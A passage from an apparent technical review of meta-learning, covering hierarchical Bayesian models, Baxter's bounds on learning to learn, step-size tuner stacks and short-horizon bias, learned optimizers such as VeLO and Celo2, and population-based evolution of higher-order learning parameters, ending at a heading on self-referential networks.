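In most runs, the learner found the correct theory with fewer than 30 trials per system, before it had identified most of the individual structures. By about 60 trials per system, it inferred structures as well as a learner that had known the correct theory from the start. It found the theory first because every system provided evidence about it. When Goodman and colleagues spread the same total number of trials over only five systems, it learned the theory very slowly. With 500 systems, it caught up with the other conditions after three trials per system.

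This is consistent with Goel and DeGroot's theorem, which compares the theory with all 50 structures together. The theory affects the observations only through those structures, so the data carry at least as much information about the whole set as about the theory. The same need not be true of a single structure, because the other 49 systems provide evidence about the theory without involving that structure.

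Identifying the theory also takes much less information than identifying the structures. Choosing among 691 equally likely theories takes about 6.5 nats, while choosing among 543 structures for each of 50 systems can take up to 315 nats. Data that supply 6.5 nats about the theory and 100 nats about the structures would be consistent with the theorem, and would identify the theory but leave most of the structures uncertain.

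Whether abstract knowledge is learned before specific knowledge depends on how similar the specific cases are. Suppose each of 100 hospitals provides one measurement with noise of variance 1, and the hospitals' true values vary around their average with variance 1. The estimate of the average then has an error variance of 0.02, compared with about 0.5 for each hospital's own value. If the variance between hospitals is 400 instead, the error variance is about 4 for the average and 1 for each hospital, so the hospitals' own values are easier to learn than the average.

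The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman describes these as two opposing effects. A higher level draws on more cases and so has a larger effective sample, but more randomness separates it from the data. The larger sample helps only if the cases cluster around the general pattern. In one experiment, Gershman varied how widely the cases were dispersed and produced both fast and slow learning of abstract knowledge with the same procedure.

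The learner in the causality simulations also had several advantages: the correct theory was among those it considered, it checked every possibility, and an observable feature marked which variables were interventions. Partial markers worked nearly as well, but without any, learning was extremely slow. Many cases are therefore not enough if the data contain few clues to what the cases have in common.

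### When an extra level improves the estimates

A higher level can be useful even if the data carry little information about it, as long as it improves the estimates at the levels below. In *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati (2025) worked out when this happens for d groups with n noisy measurements each. They compared two models that assume the groups' true values vary around a common centre, and that pull each group's measured average toward that centre to reduce the effect of noise. The shallower model sets the centre to zero. The deeper one adds a level by treating the centre as unknown, and uses an estimate of it from all the groups.

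The deeper model has a smaller expected error once the correlation between the groups' true values exceeds a threshold of order 1/d, so with many groups even a slight correlation is enough. Their formulas also show that the risk is lopsided. For 20 groups with five measurements each and noise of variance 1, the expected total squared errors are as follows.

| True values of the groups | Shallower model | Deeper model |
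|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Almost perfectly correlated | 2.57 | 0.60 |

Using the unadjusted group averages would give 4.00 in both cases. Adding an unnecessary level therefore does almost no harm, while omitting a needed one can more than quadruple the error. The advantage disappears with more measurements per group, because each group's own data are then enough.

This case is favourable to adding a level because the model is simple and the extra level adds only one unknown, about which all the groups provide evidence. Ghosh and colleagues caution that each further level requires more computation and adds hyperparameters that the data may barely determine, in which case the results depend on the statistician's initial assumptions.

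### How many tasks meta-learning needs

Baxter (2011, first published in 2000) asked in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* how much data a system needs to learn how to learn. An ordinary learner searches a fixed set of candidate solutions, called a hypothesis space. A large space is more likely to contain a good solution, but finding it takes more examples. Baxter's meta-learner sees n tasks from a common source, with m examples of each, and chooses a hypothesis space that should contain good solutions to future tasks from that source.

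Baxter's theorem requires at least 64/ε² tasks, and at least 64/ε² examples of each, for the chosen space's measured error to be within ε of its true error on new tasks. It requires more if the range of possible spaces is large. At ε = 0.1, the minimum is 6,400 tasks with 6,400 examples each, or about 41 million examples in total. This is a worst-case guarantee, so most problems probably need far fewer. In one experiment that Baxter describes, a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters, then used it successfully to learn 2,600 new ones.

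More tasks cannot fully make up for having too few examples of each. Suppose each task is a yes-or-no question with one example, and the hypothesis space contains only "always yes" and "always no". For each task, one of the two fits the example, so this nearly useless space has a measured error of zero, and a million more tasks would not change that. Testing each task's solution on separate examples corrects this measurement, but the result then describes how well the system learns from very little data, which may favour a different hypothesis space. The most efficient design for the normal distributions, with one observation per branch, therefore does not carry over directly to meta-learning.

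Suppose a neural network's lower layers calculate features that all tasks share, such as the presence of certain strokes in handwriting, and each task has its own output layer. Baxter proved that the number of examples needed per task is of order a + b/n, where a is the number needed if the right features are already known, b measures the complexity of the possible sets of features, and n is the number of tasks. With a = 100 and b = 10,000, ignoring constants, the number of examples needed per task is as follows:

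| Tasks (n) | Examples per task | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1,010,000 |

With 100 tasks, the shared features already reduce the examples needed per task by 98%, but they are guaranteed to work only on the training tasks. A guarantee on new tasks requires the number of training tasks to be of order b, as in the last row. Each new task then needs about 100 examples instead of 10,100, so after roughly 100 new tasks, the examples saved equal the million used in training.

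The saving depends on how much the tasks share. According to *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), a network that learns n tasks together, with W shared weights and k weights specific to each task, needs on the order of k + W/n examples per task. This number falls nearly in proportion to 1/n when almost all the weights are shared, but extra tasks barely help when almost all are task-specific. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not prove that learning tasks together is better than learning them separately. Baxter later proved a lower bound of the same form for networks with yes-or-no features.

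In Baxter's model, a person still has to choose the family of hypothesis spaces in advance. Learning the family too would add another level and require sampling many sources of tasks, much as learning a hypothesis space requires many tasks. With 100 sources, each with as many examples as the last row of the table, the system would need about 101 million examples. It could need far fewer if the sources had enough in common, because each source would then need fewer tasks, just as each task needs fewer examples when it shares features with others.

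## Optimizers that tune or learn other optimizers

Gradient descent can tune its own step size. The step size affects the error through the weights, so the chain rule gives a meta-gradient, which is the derivative of later performance with respect to a setting of the learning procedure. This tuning has its own step size, which gradient descent can also tune. A short calculation gives the size of the training signal at each level of such a stack.

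### The gradient of a step size

Let g_t be the gradient of the error L at the weights w_t. One update with step size α gives

w_t = w_{t−1} − α·g_{t−1}.

Increasing α moves w_t in the direction −g_{t−1}, and the error at w_t changes at the rate g_t. The meta-gradient is therefore

∂L(w_t)/∂α = −g_t · g_{t−1},

where the dot is the dot product of the two gradients. If they point the same way, a slightly larger step would have reduced the error more. If they point in opposite directions, the step was too large. The tuner changes α accordingly:

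α ← α + κ·(g_t · g_{t−1}).

Here κ is the tuner's own step size. When the tuner set the current α, it added κ times the previous dot product, so the derivative with respect to κ is

∂L(w_t)/∂κ = −(g_t · g_{t−1})·(g_{t−1} · g_{t−2}).

On the error surface L = w²/2, the gradient equals w. Near w = 0.1, with small steps, the signal is about 0.1 for the weight, 0.01 for α and 0.0001 for κ. Each signal is the product of two successive signals from the level below, so the next level's signal would be about 10⁻⁸. In general, the signal at level k is about the gradient to the power 2^k, counting the weight as level 0.

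Near w = 10 the same formula gives 10, 100 and 10,000, so the signal grows with depth. Multiplying the error function by 100 would have the same effect at w = 0.1, because the gradient there would become 10. The raw size of the derivative depends on the units of the error, so it is a poor measure of how much a level could contribute. The derivative's size still matters in practice because plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to it. With a step size of 0.01 at every level, an update near w = 0.1 changes the weight by 0.001, α by 0.0001 and κ by 0.000001.

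### Normalized updates

A normalized update uses only the direction of the gradient and moves by a fixed amount. For a single weight,

w_t = w_{t−1} − α·sign(g_{t−1}).

The derivative with respect to α is now −g_t·sign(g_{t−1}), whose size is 0.1 instead of 0.01. If the tuner's update is normalized too, the derivative with respect to κ is also 0.1. Each further level multiplies the signal by 1 or −1, so its size stays the same.

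| Level | What it changes | Signal with plain updates | Signal with normalized updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the weight | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | α | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | κ | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | the step size that tunes κ | 0.00000001 | 0.1 |

In this example, normalization keeps the signal's size the same at every depth but does not make the signal more reliable. Suppose the true gradient keeps the same sign from one update to the next, and each noisy sample independently has the right sign 90% of the time. Two successive samples then agree, as they should, 82% of the time. If each sample is right only 60% of the time, they agree 52% of the time, so the tuner takes full-sized steps in nearly random directions.

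Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, partly normalizes its updates. It divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients.

### Stacks of tuners

Working out these derivatives by hand becomes impractical after a few levels. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, used automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives from the program itself, to build stacks of optimizers of any height. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in a single pass through the data. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reached 77.5% accuracy, and adding one tuner raised this to 88.4%. A separate run that used the tuner's final step size of 0.145 from the start reached 88.8%, so having to find the step size during training reduced accuracy only slightly.

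They then built taller stacks in which every level started with the same step size. Each added level allowed the starting step size to be roughly ten times smaller, until the results stopped changing after five or six levels.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the weights are on a long, even slope where every gradient is 1, and every step size in the stack starts at 0.000001. A single tuner adds the same amount to α at each update. With two tuners, the amount added grows with each update, and with three, it grows at an increasing rate.

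| Tuners in the stack | α after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.18 |

All of the stacks did badly when the common starting value was above 100. On L = w²/2 with w = 1, for example, a step size of 100 moves the weight to −99. If κ is also 100, the tuner then correctly lowers α, but by far too much, from 100 to −9,800, and the next update moves the weight to about −970,000.

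The revised paper by Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022), also titled *Gradient Descent*, tested larger networks, including one that predicts the next character in Tolstoy's writing. The table gives that network's perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Starting step size | Fixed | With one tuner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (too small) | 8.71 | 6.51 |
| 0.002 (an expert's choice) | 5.27 | 5.41 |
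| 0.01 (too large) | 5.77 | 5.45 |

The tuner helped considerably when the step size was much too small, but made no clear difference when an expert had already chosen a good one. The benefit was greater when Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned a large image-recognition network. With a step size of 0.000001, the network had an error rate of 91.5%, which one tuner reduced to 11%. Adding a second tuner allowed significant progress from a starting value of 0.01, which was too large for one tuner alone.

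Each level added only 1–2% to the running time, because all the levels learn from the same training run. This stack would correspond to H = 1 in the calculation that multiplies computation by H trials at every level. However, a tuner that evaluates a step size after a single update may get it wrong.

The higher levels still needed some manual settings. With larger networks, the calculation diverged if the upper step sizes started too high, so Chandra and colleagues started each level's step size lower than that of the level below. They also used two sets of values, with the first tuner's step size set to 100 when α started between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, and to 0.001 when α started at 10⁻³ or above. A user would need a rough idea of whether the original step size was too small, which is part of what the tuners are supposed to determine.

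Chandra and colleagues present the reduced sensitivity as an advantage, and it does help engineers, because a setting that hardly affects the result is easy to choose. But sensitivity to a setting is also the signal used to improve it. If changing a setting tenfold leaves the error the same, a tuner has no basis for choosing a better value. The convergence after five or six levels therefore suggests that a seventh would have very little to improve. The 2019 experiment varied all the starting values together and the 2022 experiments varied the bottom one, so the evidence about the top setting is indirect. The upper levels can also matter a great deal when the lower settings start badly, as the image-recognition example shows, and become nearly irrelevant once those settings are good.

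### Short trials favour small step sizes

The meta-gradient −g_t · g_{t−1} scores a step size by the error immediately after one update. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this kind of scoring can favour step sizes that are far too small. They call this short-horizon bias, where the horizon is the number of updates made before measuring the error.

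In a simple picture, the error surface is a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently toward the lowest point. Noise in the gradients throws the weights from side to side. A smaller step size quickly reduces this movement, and with it the error, but slows progress along the floor.

In this example, the error is (x² + 0.01y²)/2, where x is the position across the valley and y is the position along it. Noise of variance 1 affects only the gradient across the valley. At the start, movement across the valley contributes 0.5 to the expected error, and distance along it contributes 0.3. Two schedules compare as follows.

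| Step size | Expected error after 100 updates | Expected error after 1,500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 throughout | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 1 for 1,000 updates, then 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.005 |

A trial of 100 updates picks the schedule that ends up with more than 30 times the error.

Wu and colleagues proved that the bias requires both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, or with the same curvature in every direction, the step size that is best for the next update is also best in the long run. In a noisy problem with 1,000 dimensions, the schedule that minimized the error one update ahead had an expected error of 63.86 after 250 updates, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule optimized for the full 250 updates.

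The same effect appeared in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The outer loop chose the initial step size and how quickly it decreased, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 updates. After 20,000 updates, the schedule chosen with the shortest horizon had more than a thousand times the training error of the one chosen with the longest. The difference in the share of digits misclassified was smaller, but the 100-update schedule still left the network badly undertrained.

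Wu and colleagues removed the noise from the short trials by using the same batch of examples throughout each one, but this did not solve the problem. The outer loop chose step sizes that were too large, and training became unstable. They also warn that a better outer loop can make matters worse, because it will find the setting that scores best on the flawed measure, while a weaker one may happen to stop at a reasonable step size.

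This seems to conflict with the success of the tuners in the stacks, which look only one update ahead. Part of the explanation may be that most of the benefit came from correcting a bad starting value. When the step size is 10,000 times too small, even a one-update trial favours increasing it. One result from Chandra and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Over 500 passes through a set of small photographs, a tuner learned to reduce the step size much as a hand-designed schedule did, and matched the schedule's final test error. They also cite encouraging results with large models of the type used for translation, so these tuners can still be useful in practice despite short-horizon bias.

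### Long trials and noisy meta-gradients

A longer horizon means differentiating through more updates. For one weight with curvature h, let u be the derivative of the weight with respect to a constant step size α. At each update it becomes

u ← (1 − αh)·u − g.

If αh = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 0.9 and the influence of old updates fades. If the curvature is negative and αh = −0.1, the factor is 1.1, and over 100 updates an early contribution grows nearly 14,000-fold. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) observed this dilemma in practice in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*. Short sequences of updates gave strongly biased meta-gradients, and long ones made the meta-gradients explode. To address this, they combined two unbiased estimates of the gradient of a smoothed error, adjusting the weight on each during training. The resulting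 optimizer trained one kind of image network faster than well-tuned standard methods.

Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because an agent has to estimate its gradients from a limited number of attempts at the task. Noise in the inner updates then biases the meta-gradient, as it does in nested optimization. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this part of the bias is at most

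C·((1 + αc)^K − 1)·σ / (c·√n).

K is the number of inner updates, α is their step size, and n is the number of attempts sampled for each update. σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a sampled gradient. The constants c and C limit how quickly the inner and outer gradients can change.

With αc = 0.1, the factor (1 + αc)^K − 1 is 0.1 for one inner update, 0.61 for five, 1.59 for ten and 116 for fifty. Going from one update to ten raises the bound 16-fold. Since the bias falls only with the square root of n, keeping the bound constant would take about 254 times as many attempts per update. The real bias may be smaller than this upper bound, but in small simulated problems Liu and colleagues found that the bias grew exponentially with K and fell with n, as predicted.

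They identified another bias that arises when standard software calculates the meta-gradient. Changing an agent's behaviour also changes which experiences it collects, and the software leaves out part of this effect. For many existing methods, the omission matters only when there are several inner updates. In one test, the uncorrected meta-gradient correlated only weakly with the exact one after five inner updates, while a corrected version still tracked it fairly well.

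These biases can make a higher level harmful. On Atari video games, Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary learning algorithm with versions in which an outer loop adjusted two of its settings through three inner updates. Without a corrected meta-gradient, these versions could do worse than the ordinary algorithm. Correcting the meta-gradient improved their performance substantially. In another experiment, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that took its opponent's learning into account failed when it used 128 samples to estimate that learning but succeeded when it used 1,024.

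*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to lengthen the horizon without differentiating through every update. The learner makes K updates, then continues for L more. The outer loop treats the later result as a fixed target and adjusts the settings so that the first K updates end closer to it. With K = 10 and L = 90, the target reflects progress over 100 updates, but the derivative passes through only ten. If each update multiplies old contributions by 1.1, they grow about 2.6-fold over ten updates, compared with nearly 14,000-fold over 100. The method set a new record among agents that learn without a model of the game on a standard set of Atari games.

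Such a target is useful only if the L extra updates improve the learner. The learner could settle at a point where they don't, and the target would then be easy to match but worthless. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) checked for this in networks that each store a single signal, such as an image. The learner consistently remained behind its target, so the target still provided a training signal. Bootstrapping also improved performance and made training steadier when the K updates already matched the number used in testing, so it does more than correct a horizon that is too short.

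### VeLO

A step-size tuner adjusts one or a few numbers. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) proposed learning the entire update rule instead. A neural network receives the gradients of the network being trained and outputs the changes to that network's weights. The outer loop trains this learned optimizer on many example tasks, a process called meta-training.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made the largest attempt, VeLO, which they meta-trained with about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is Google's specialised chip for machine learning). In VeLO, a larger network takes in information about each group of weights, including the size of its gradients, the current error and the fraction of training completed. It then generates a tiny network, with only two layers of four units, that computes the update for each weight. The second network needs to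 be tiny because it runs for every weight at every update.

The meta-training tasks were randomly generated combinations of data, network type and size, and included training other learned optimizers. The outer loop made small random changes to VeLO's weights, trained networks with the altered versions and moved the weights toward the changes that gave lower final errors. This procedure, called evolution strategies, needs no derivative through the training run, so it avoids exploding meta-gradients. Metz and colleagues also ran every inner training to completion. Both choices took a great deal of computation. To stop tasks with large errors from dominating, Metz and colleagues scaled the meta-gradient from each task to the same length before averaging.

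Without tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 test tasks, which were fairly small, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. On more than 85% of the tasks, it also beat a hand-designed optimizer for which Metz and colleagues had tried 1,000 combinations of settings per task. If the fourfold speedup had applied to ordinary training generally, VeLO would have saved as much computation as its meta-training used once people had run it on jobs that would otherwise take about 5,300 TPU-months in total.

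VeLO did worse on tasks unlike those in its meta-training. It fell behind tuned optimizers on networks with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer. Meta-training used runs of up to 20,000 updates, then runs of up to 200,000 in a final phase. On one chemistry task, VeLO was far better than the baseline for about 150,000 updates, but runs of 200,000 or more ended with higher errors than shorter ones. Completing every inner run removed the bias within the range of meta-training but did not make the optimizer reliable beyond that range.

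Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, retested VeLO on four larger tasks from a public benchmark, covering image recognition, medical imaging, molecules and online advertising. They compared it with five standard optimizers at their default settings. Each optimizer had to reach a target error on either the training examples or separate validation examples within a fixed time or number of updates. A score of 1 means an optimizer was the fastest on every task.

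| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by updates | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, set for 75% of the run | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The last row concerns VeLO's one required input, the planned number of updates. On the advertising task, VeLO reached the training target when this number was set to 75% of the available run, but missed it at 100%. On the molecular task, the reverse happened. Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO does have a setting that needs tuning, contrary to the original claim.

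VeLO's validation scores were good, although its meta-training had aimed only to reduce training error. Rezk and colleagues suggest that on several tasks, reducing the training error further would have made predictions on new examples worse, so slower training helped by accident. Four tasks are too few for a general ranking, and VeLO achieved the lowest training error on the molecular task. But the comparison undermines the argument that one very large meta-training effort would benefit all of machine learning. The 83 earlier tasks resembled the ones VeLO had learned from, and much of its advantage disappeared on tasks that did not.

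### Smaller and cheaper learned optimizers

Later researchers mostly tried to make learned optimizers transfer better with much less meta-training. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that work in 2024 and 2025 greatly reduced the computation but lost some of VeLO's performance. One optimizer from this work, Celo, took 24 GPU-hours to meta-train but failed to transfer to large tasks. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the failure to learning the update rule and the step-size schedule together.

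*PyLO* (2025) made VeLO and a smaller learned optimizer easier to use in common software. It raised VeLO's speed on an image-recognition network from about 50 to 191 examples per second. Both optimizers performed substantially better with a conventional step-size schedule and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. An optimizer that was supposed to learn its own schedule would not benefit from a human-designed one if the learned schedule were already good.

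Celo2 learns only the update rule and leaves the step size and its schedule to the user. It also normalizes its output, so the learned network determines the direction of an update and the relative changes to the weights, but not the update's overall size. Its meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks, all classifying images of 8 by 8 pixels. VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, roughly 650,000 times as many chip-hours, although the chips differ.

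Moudgil and colleagues tested these choices on a language model with 30 million weights. Normalization reduced the validation error from 3.961 to 3.812. Randomly rescaling the weights of the practice networks, so that meta-training covers a wider range of gradients, had a larger effect, and without it the error was 4.417.

Celo2 remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its practice tasks, and outperformed both VeLO and a tuned version of Adam. On a large image-recognition task it ran for 50,000 updates, 25 times as long as any run in meta-training, and reached VeLO's final error in about half as many updates. So a low-compute training signal from tiny tasks can be useful on very large ones, at least for the update direction. The step size transfers poorly, perhaps because it depends more than the direction does on the length of the run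 and the size of the network.

Celo2 compares less favourably with Muon, a hand-designed optimizer introduced in 2024. On a language model with 124 million weights, the best version of Celo2 finished with an error of 3.35588 and Muon with 3.35636. The two methods differed only in that Celo2 used the learned rule where Muon used a running average of past gradients. Learning this part of the optimizer therefore made almost no difference to the final error, although Celo2 was ahead for most of the run. The default version of Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.36785. In the configuration that includes Muon's processing of the updates, Celo2 took 1.3 times as long as Adam.

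*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) addresses the problem of long training runs. Its optimizers also learned from only four tiny image tasks, and they transferred less well to networks of different sizes than strong hand-designed optimizers did. The paper attributes this partly to limited computation and argues that large-scale meta-training is crucial for broader use. Whether it is crucial remains an open question, because VeLO had far more meta-training than Celo2 but transferred less well.

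### Learned optimizers that train themselves

In all these systems, a hand-designed procedure trained the learned optimizer. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) tested whether a trained learned optimizer could replace that procedure. An optimizer was first meta-trained in the usual way, with Adam in the outer loop. It then took Adam's place in the outer loop to train new learned optimizers from scratch.

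For the first 10,000 outer updates, the original optimizer trained new optimizers about as well as a carefully tuned Adam did, even though training an optimizer was unlike any of the tasks in its own meta-training. After that, the new optimizers got worse. The outer run was now longer than the inner runs used to meta-train the original optimizer, which had lasted 10,000 updates. The experimenters suggested using longer inner runs in meta-training.

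That remedy takes a lot of computation if the aim is an optimizer specialised in training optimizers, because each practice run would then be a complete meta-training run. With 10,000 outer updates, each requiring a full inner run of 10,000 updates, a single practice run would take 100 million bottom-level updates.

Metz (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, trained learned optimizers without any hand-designed optimizers. The experiment started with a population of learned optimizers with random weights, which trained ordinary networks and also supplied the updates to their own weights. At the level above, a simple evolutionary procedure called population-based training guided the process by comparing the optimizers. Progress was slow at first because random optimizers are poor at training anything, but it accelerated as the optimizers became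 better at improving themselves.

This is a real positive feedback loop, and it shows that a learned optimizer can start training without an expert-designed one. But random optimizers have much room for improvement, so early acceleration is weak evidence about what happens once the optimizers are good. The loop also depended on a top-level selection procedure that people had designed and the optimizers could not change. A year later, Metz and the other developers of VeLO tried using it to train other learned optimizers and judged that self-improvement was still out of reach.

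## Evolution with several orders of learning parameters

The population-based training that guided Metz's learned optimizers is a simple form of evolution that keeps the best candidates in each round and copies them with small changes. Evolution needs no meta-gradients, but it scores candidates only on their current performance, so one that improves unusually fast has no advantage until its performance has improved. Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, worked out when this selection still favours better learning, better learning of learning, and so on.

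### The model and its two theorems

Each individual in the model is a list of numbers, x_0 to x_n. Its fitness is x_0. Every generation, x_1 shifts x_0, x_2 shifts x_1, and so on up the list:

x_i ← x_i + x_{i+1} + noise, for every i below n

x_n ← x_n + noise

The noise for each number is drawn separately from the same normal distribution. The k individuals with the highest x_0 survive, and mutated copies of them make up the next population. Each such round is a generation. Lu and colleagues call a number's position in the list its order, which corresponds to a level in a stack of learners.

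The theorems describe the effect of raising one individual's x_n by δ. If each generation has only one survivor, the increase does not change the individual's expected number of descendants after n + 1 generations, for any order above 1. If there are two or more survivors, the increase raises that expected number for every order.

With a single survivor, the whole population descends from one individual after the first selection. A higher x_2 or x_3 has not yet affected anyone's fitness by then, and afterwards there are no rival lineages left to beat. (Order 1 is an exception because one update comes before the first selection.)

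For two or more survivors, the proof compares two populations that differ only in that one number and receive the same random mutations. All fitnesses are the same in both for n − 1 generations. In generation n, every descendant of the altered individual is fitter by exactly δ and no other fitness changes, so the altered individual cannot have fewer surviving descendants than before. The extra δ also has some chance of lifting a descendant past a rival that would otherwise have outranked it, so the expected number of surviving descendants is strictly larger.

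The theorem gives the direction of selection but not its strength, which depends on how long rival lineages coexist. If each generation has k survivors and all lineages are about equally fit, two survivors have different parents with probability about 1 − 1/k, and different ancestors n generations back with probability about (1 − 1/k)^n. With two survivors, the probability of different ancestors is 50% one generation back, 25% two back and 0.1% ten back. With 1,024 survivors, it is still 99% ten back. A small surviving population therefore makes the signal less reliable at each higher order, even though the theorem still holds.

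### Delay against leverage

A change in x_n takes n generations to reach fitness, but its effect then grows quickly. After t generations, a unit change has moved fitness by the binomial coefficient C(t, n), because the change has to move down the list n times and there are C(t, n) ways to choose the generations in which it does so.

The table compares this effect with the noise, which is the standard deviation of the total change in fitness from mutations by then. The calculation assumes mutations with a standard deviation of 1, no selection, and a list that ends at the order in question.

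| Order changed | Effect after 3 generations | Noise after 3 generations | Effect after 10 generations | Noise after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 10 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 45 | 56 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 120 | 123 |

A change at order 3 has the smallest effect and is the hardest to detect after three generations, but after ten generations it has the largest effect and is the easiest to detect. In this model, the higher-order signal takes longer to appear but is not ultimately weaker or less reliable.

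The time available limits how many orders are useful. After t generations, the effect is largest at about order t/2. With ten generations, it is 252 at order 5, 1 at order 10 and zero above that. Scoring after too few generations therefore undervalues high orders, much as short-horizon bias undervalues large step sizes.

The model also needs unusually few fitness measurements, because one per individual is used for every order at once. A change at order n takes n generations to show an effect. If each level instead runs H complete trials of the level below, one evaluation at level n takes H^n trials.

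### Simulations and forecasting

Lu and colleagues simulated populations of 2,048 and averaged the results over 1,024 runs. With two survivors per generation, fitness eventually grew roughly as the nth power of time, where n is the number of higher-order parameters. With one survivor, average fitness was about the same however many orders there were. So even the weak selection that two survivors allow was enough to act on the higher-order parameters.

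They also tried a self-referential version, in which x_n shifts itself and so doubles every generation, apart from noise. Fitness grew exponentially, but they consider this exact form unsuitable for most problems.

In these simulations, a higher number is always better at every order. The forecasting experiments were more demanding, because x_0 had to follow a moving target and fitness was the negative of the error. Each population of 16,384 individuals evolved for 4,096 generations, with 1,024 individuals surviving each generation. The table gives the average error over 64 runs.

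| Target | Highest order 1 | Highest order 2 | Highest order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| t² | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(t) | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| sin(t sin(t)) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A straight line has a constant slope, which x_1 can store, so higher orders add only noise. Adding order 2 made the error 25 times as large, and adding order 3 made it 135 times as large. The slope of t² changes at a constant rate, which x_2 can store. Adding order 2 reduced the error by 90%, while order 3 reduced the remaining error by only 27%. On the sine wave, order 2 made little difference and order 3 increased the error. On the last target, which oscillates faster and faster, each added order roughly halved the error.

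The useful depth therefore depends on how the target moves, and too many orders can be worse than too few. Using smaller mutations at higher orders may avoid part of this harm. All the orders shared one mutation scale, and the smallest that Lu and colleagues tried was 0.01. To follow t² at the speed they used, x_2 only has to be 0.0002, so a typical mutation is at least 50 times the value needed. Chandra and colleagues similarly had to use smaller starting step sizes at the upper levels of their optimizer stacks.

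### Keeping rivals or waiting longer

*Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (Frans and Witkowski, 2021) introduced the one-parameter model that Lu and colleagues extended. In the original version, the extra parameter sets the size of mutations to fitness instead of adding to fitness directly. When Frans and Witkowski kept every genome until its share of the population fell below one in a thousand, mutations became steadily larger and fitness rose at an increasing rate. When they kept only the best genome, mutation size showed no trend, although fitness was higher at first because every offspring came from the best genome. Some language-model agents that rewrite themselves also let weaker candidates survive, by keeping archives of past agents.

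In another of their simulations, good locations were evenly spaced and their values changed every ten generations. The surviving genomes either stayed put or jumped almost exactly the distance to a neighbouring good location, a pattern that helped them on a harder map. When the values never changed, selection instead reduced mutation as far as possible. The higher-order signal can therefore reverse, because a population that has already found the best answer gains nothing from the ability to learn.

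The benefit was also mixed on a simulated robot arm, where scores closer to zero are better. After 50 generations on a new goal, the evolved population averaged −2.97, while one that started from scratch averaged −9.98. But the best individual from scratch scored −2.24, and the best evolved one scored −2.96. Frans and Witkowski suggest that the evolved genomes had stopped mutating a part of the network that was still slightly wrong.

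Keeping many lineages is unnecessary if each candidate gets a long enough trial. Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, evolved a network of 70 artificial neurons with three nested loops:

- Within a trial, the network's activity stores two signals, each 0 or 1, and produces a response.
- Over 400 trials of one task, the network's connections change in response to reward, so that it learns the rule linking signals to response.
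- Over 1,000 generations, evolution adjusts the initial connections and how readily each one changes.

The evolved network learned to judge whether the two signals were the same, a task that was not used during its evolution. Before evolution, it barely improved over the 400 trials. With the middle loop disabled, it failed even on the tasks used during evolution, so this small network needed the extra level. A larger one might have learned the rules through its activity alone.

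In Miconi's experiment, only one genome, a weighted combination of many mutated copies, passed to the next generation. The theorem about single survivors does not apply because Miconi scored each copy on the last 100 trials of its lifetime, by which time its ability to learn had affected its results. This takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 copies per generation, evolution used 400 million trials, or 20 billion time steps.

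Long trials have another drawback if the candidate changes while it is being tested. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (Yom, 2026) notes that performance lags behind the ability to learn, so a candidate may have lost that ability by the time its results stand out. In a small simulation, the best candidate's learning ability peaked at about time 0.25, but the candidates' performances were easiest to tell apart at about time 1. Copying the winner's state at time 1 would therefore have produced a worse learner. Yom's solution is to pick the winner late but breed from its earlier state, so that the improvement isn't lost during the wait to measure it. This isn't necessary when the candidate is a simple list of numbers that stays fixed during the trial.

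### Self-referential networks

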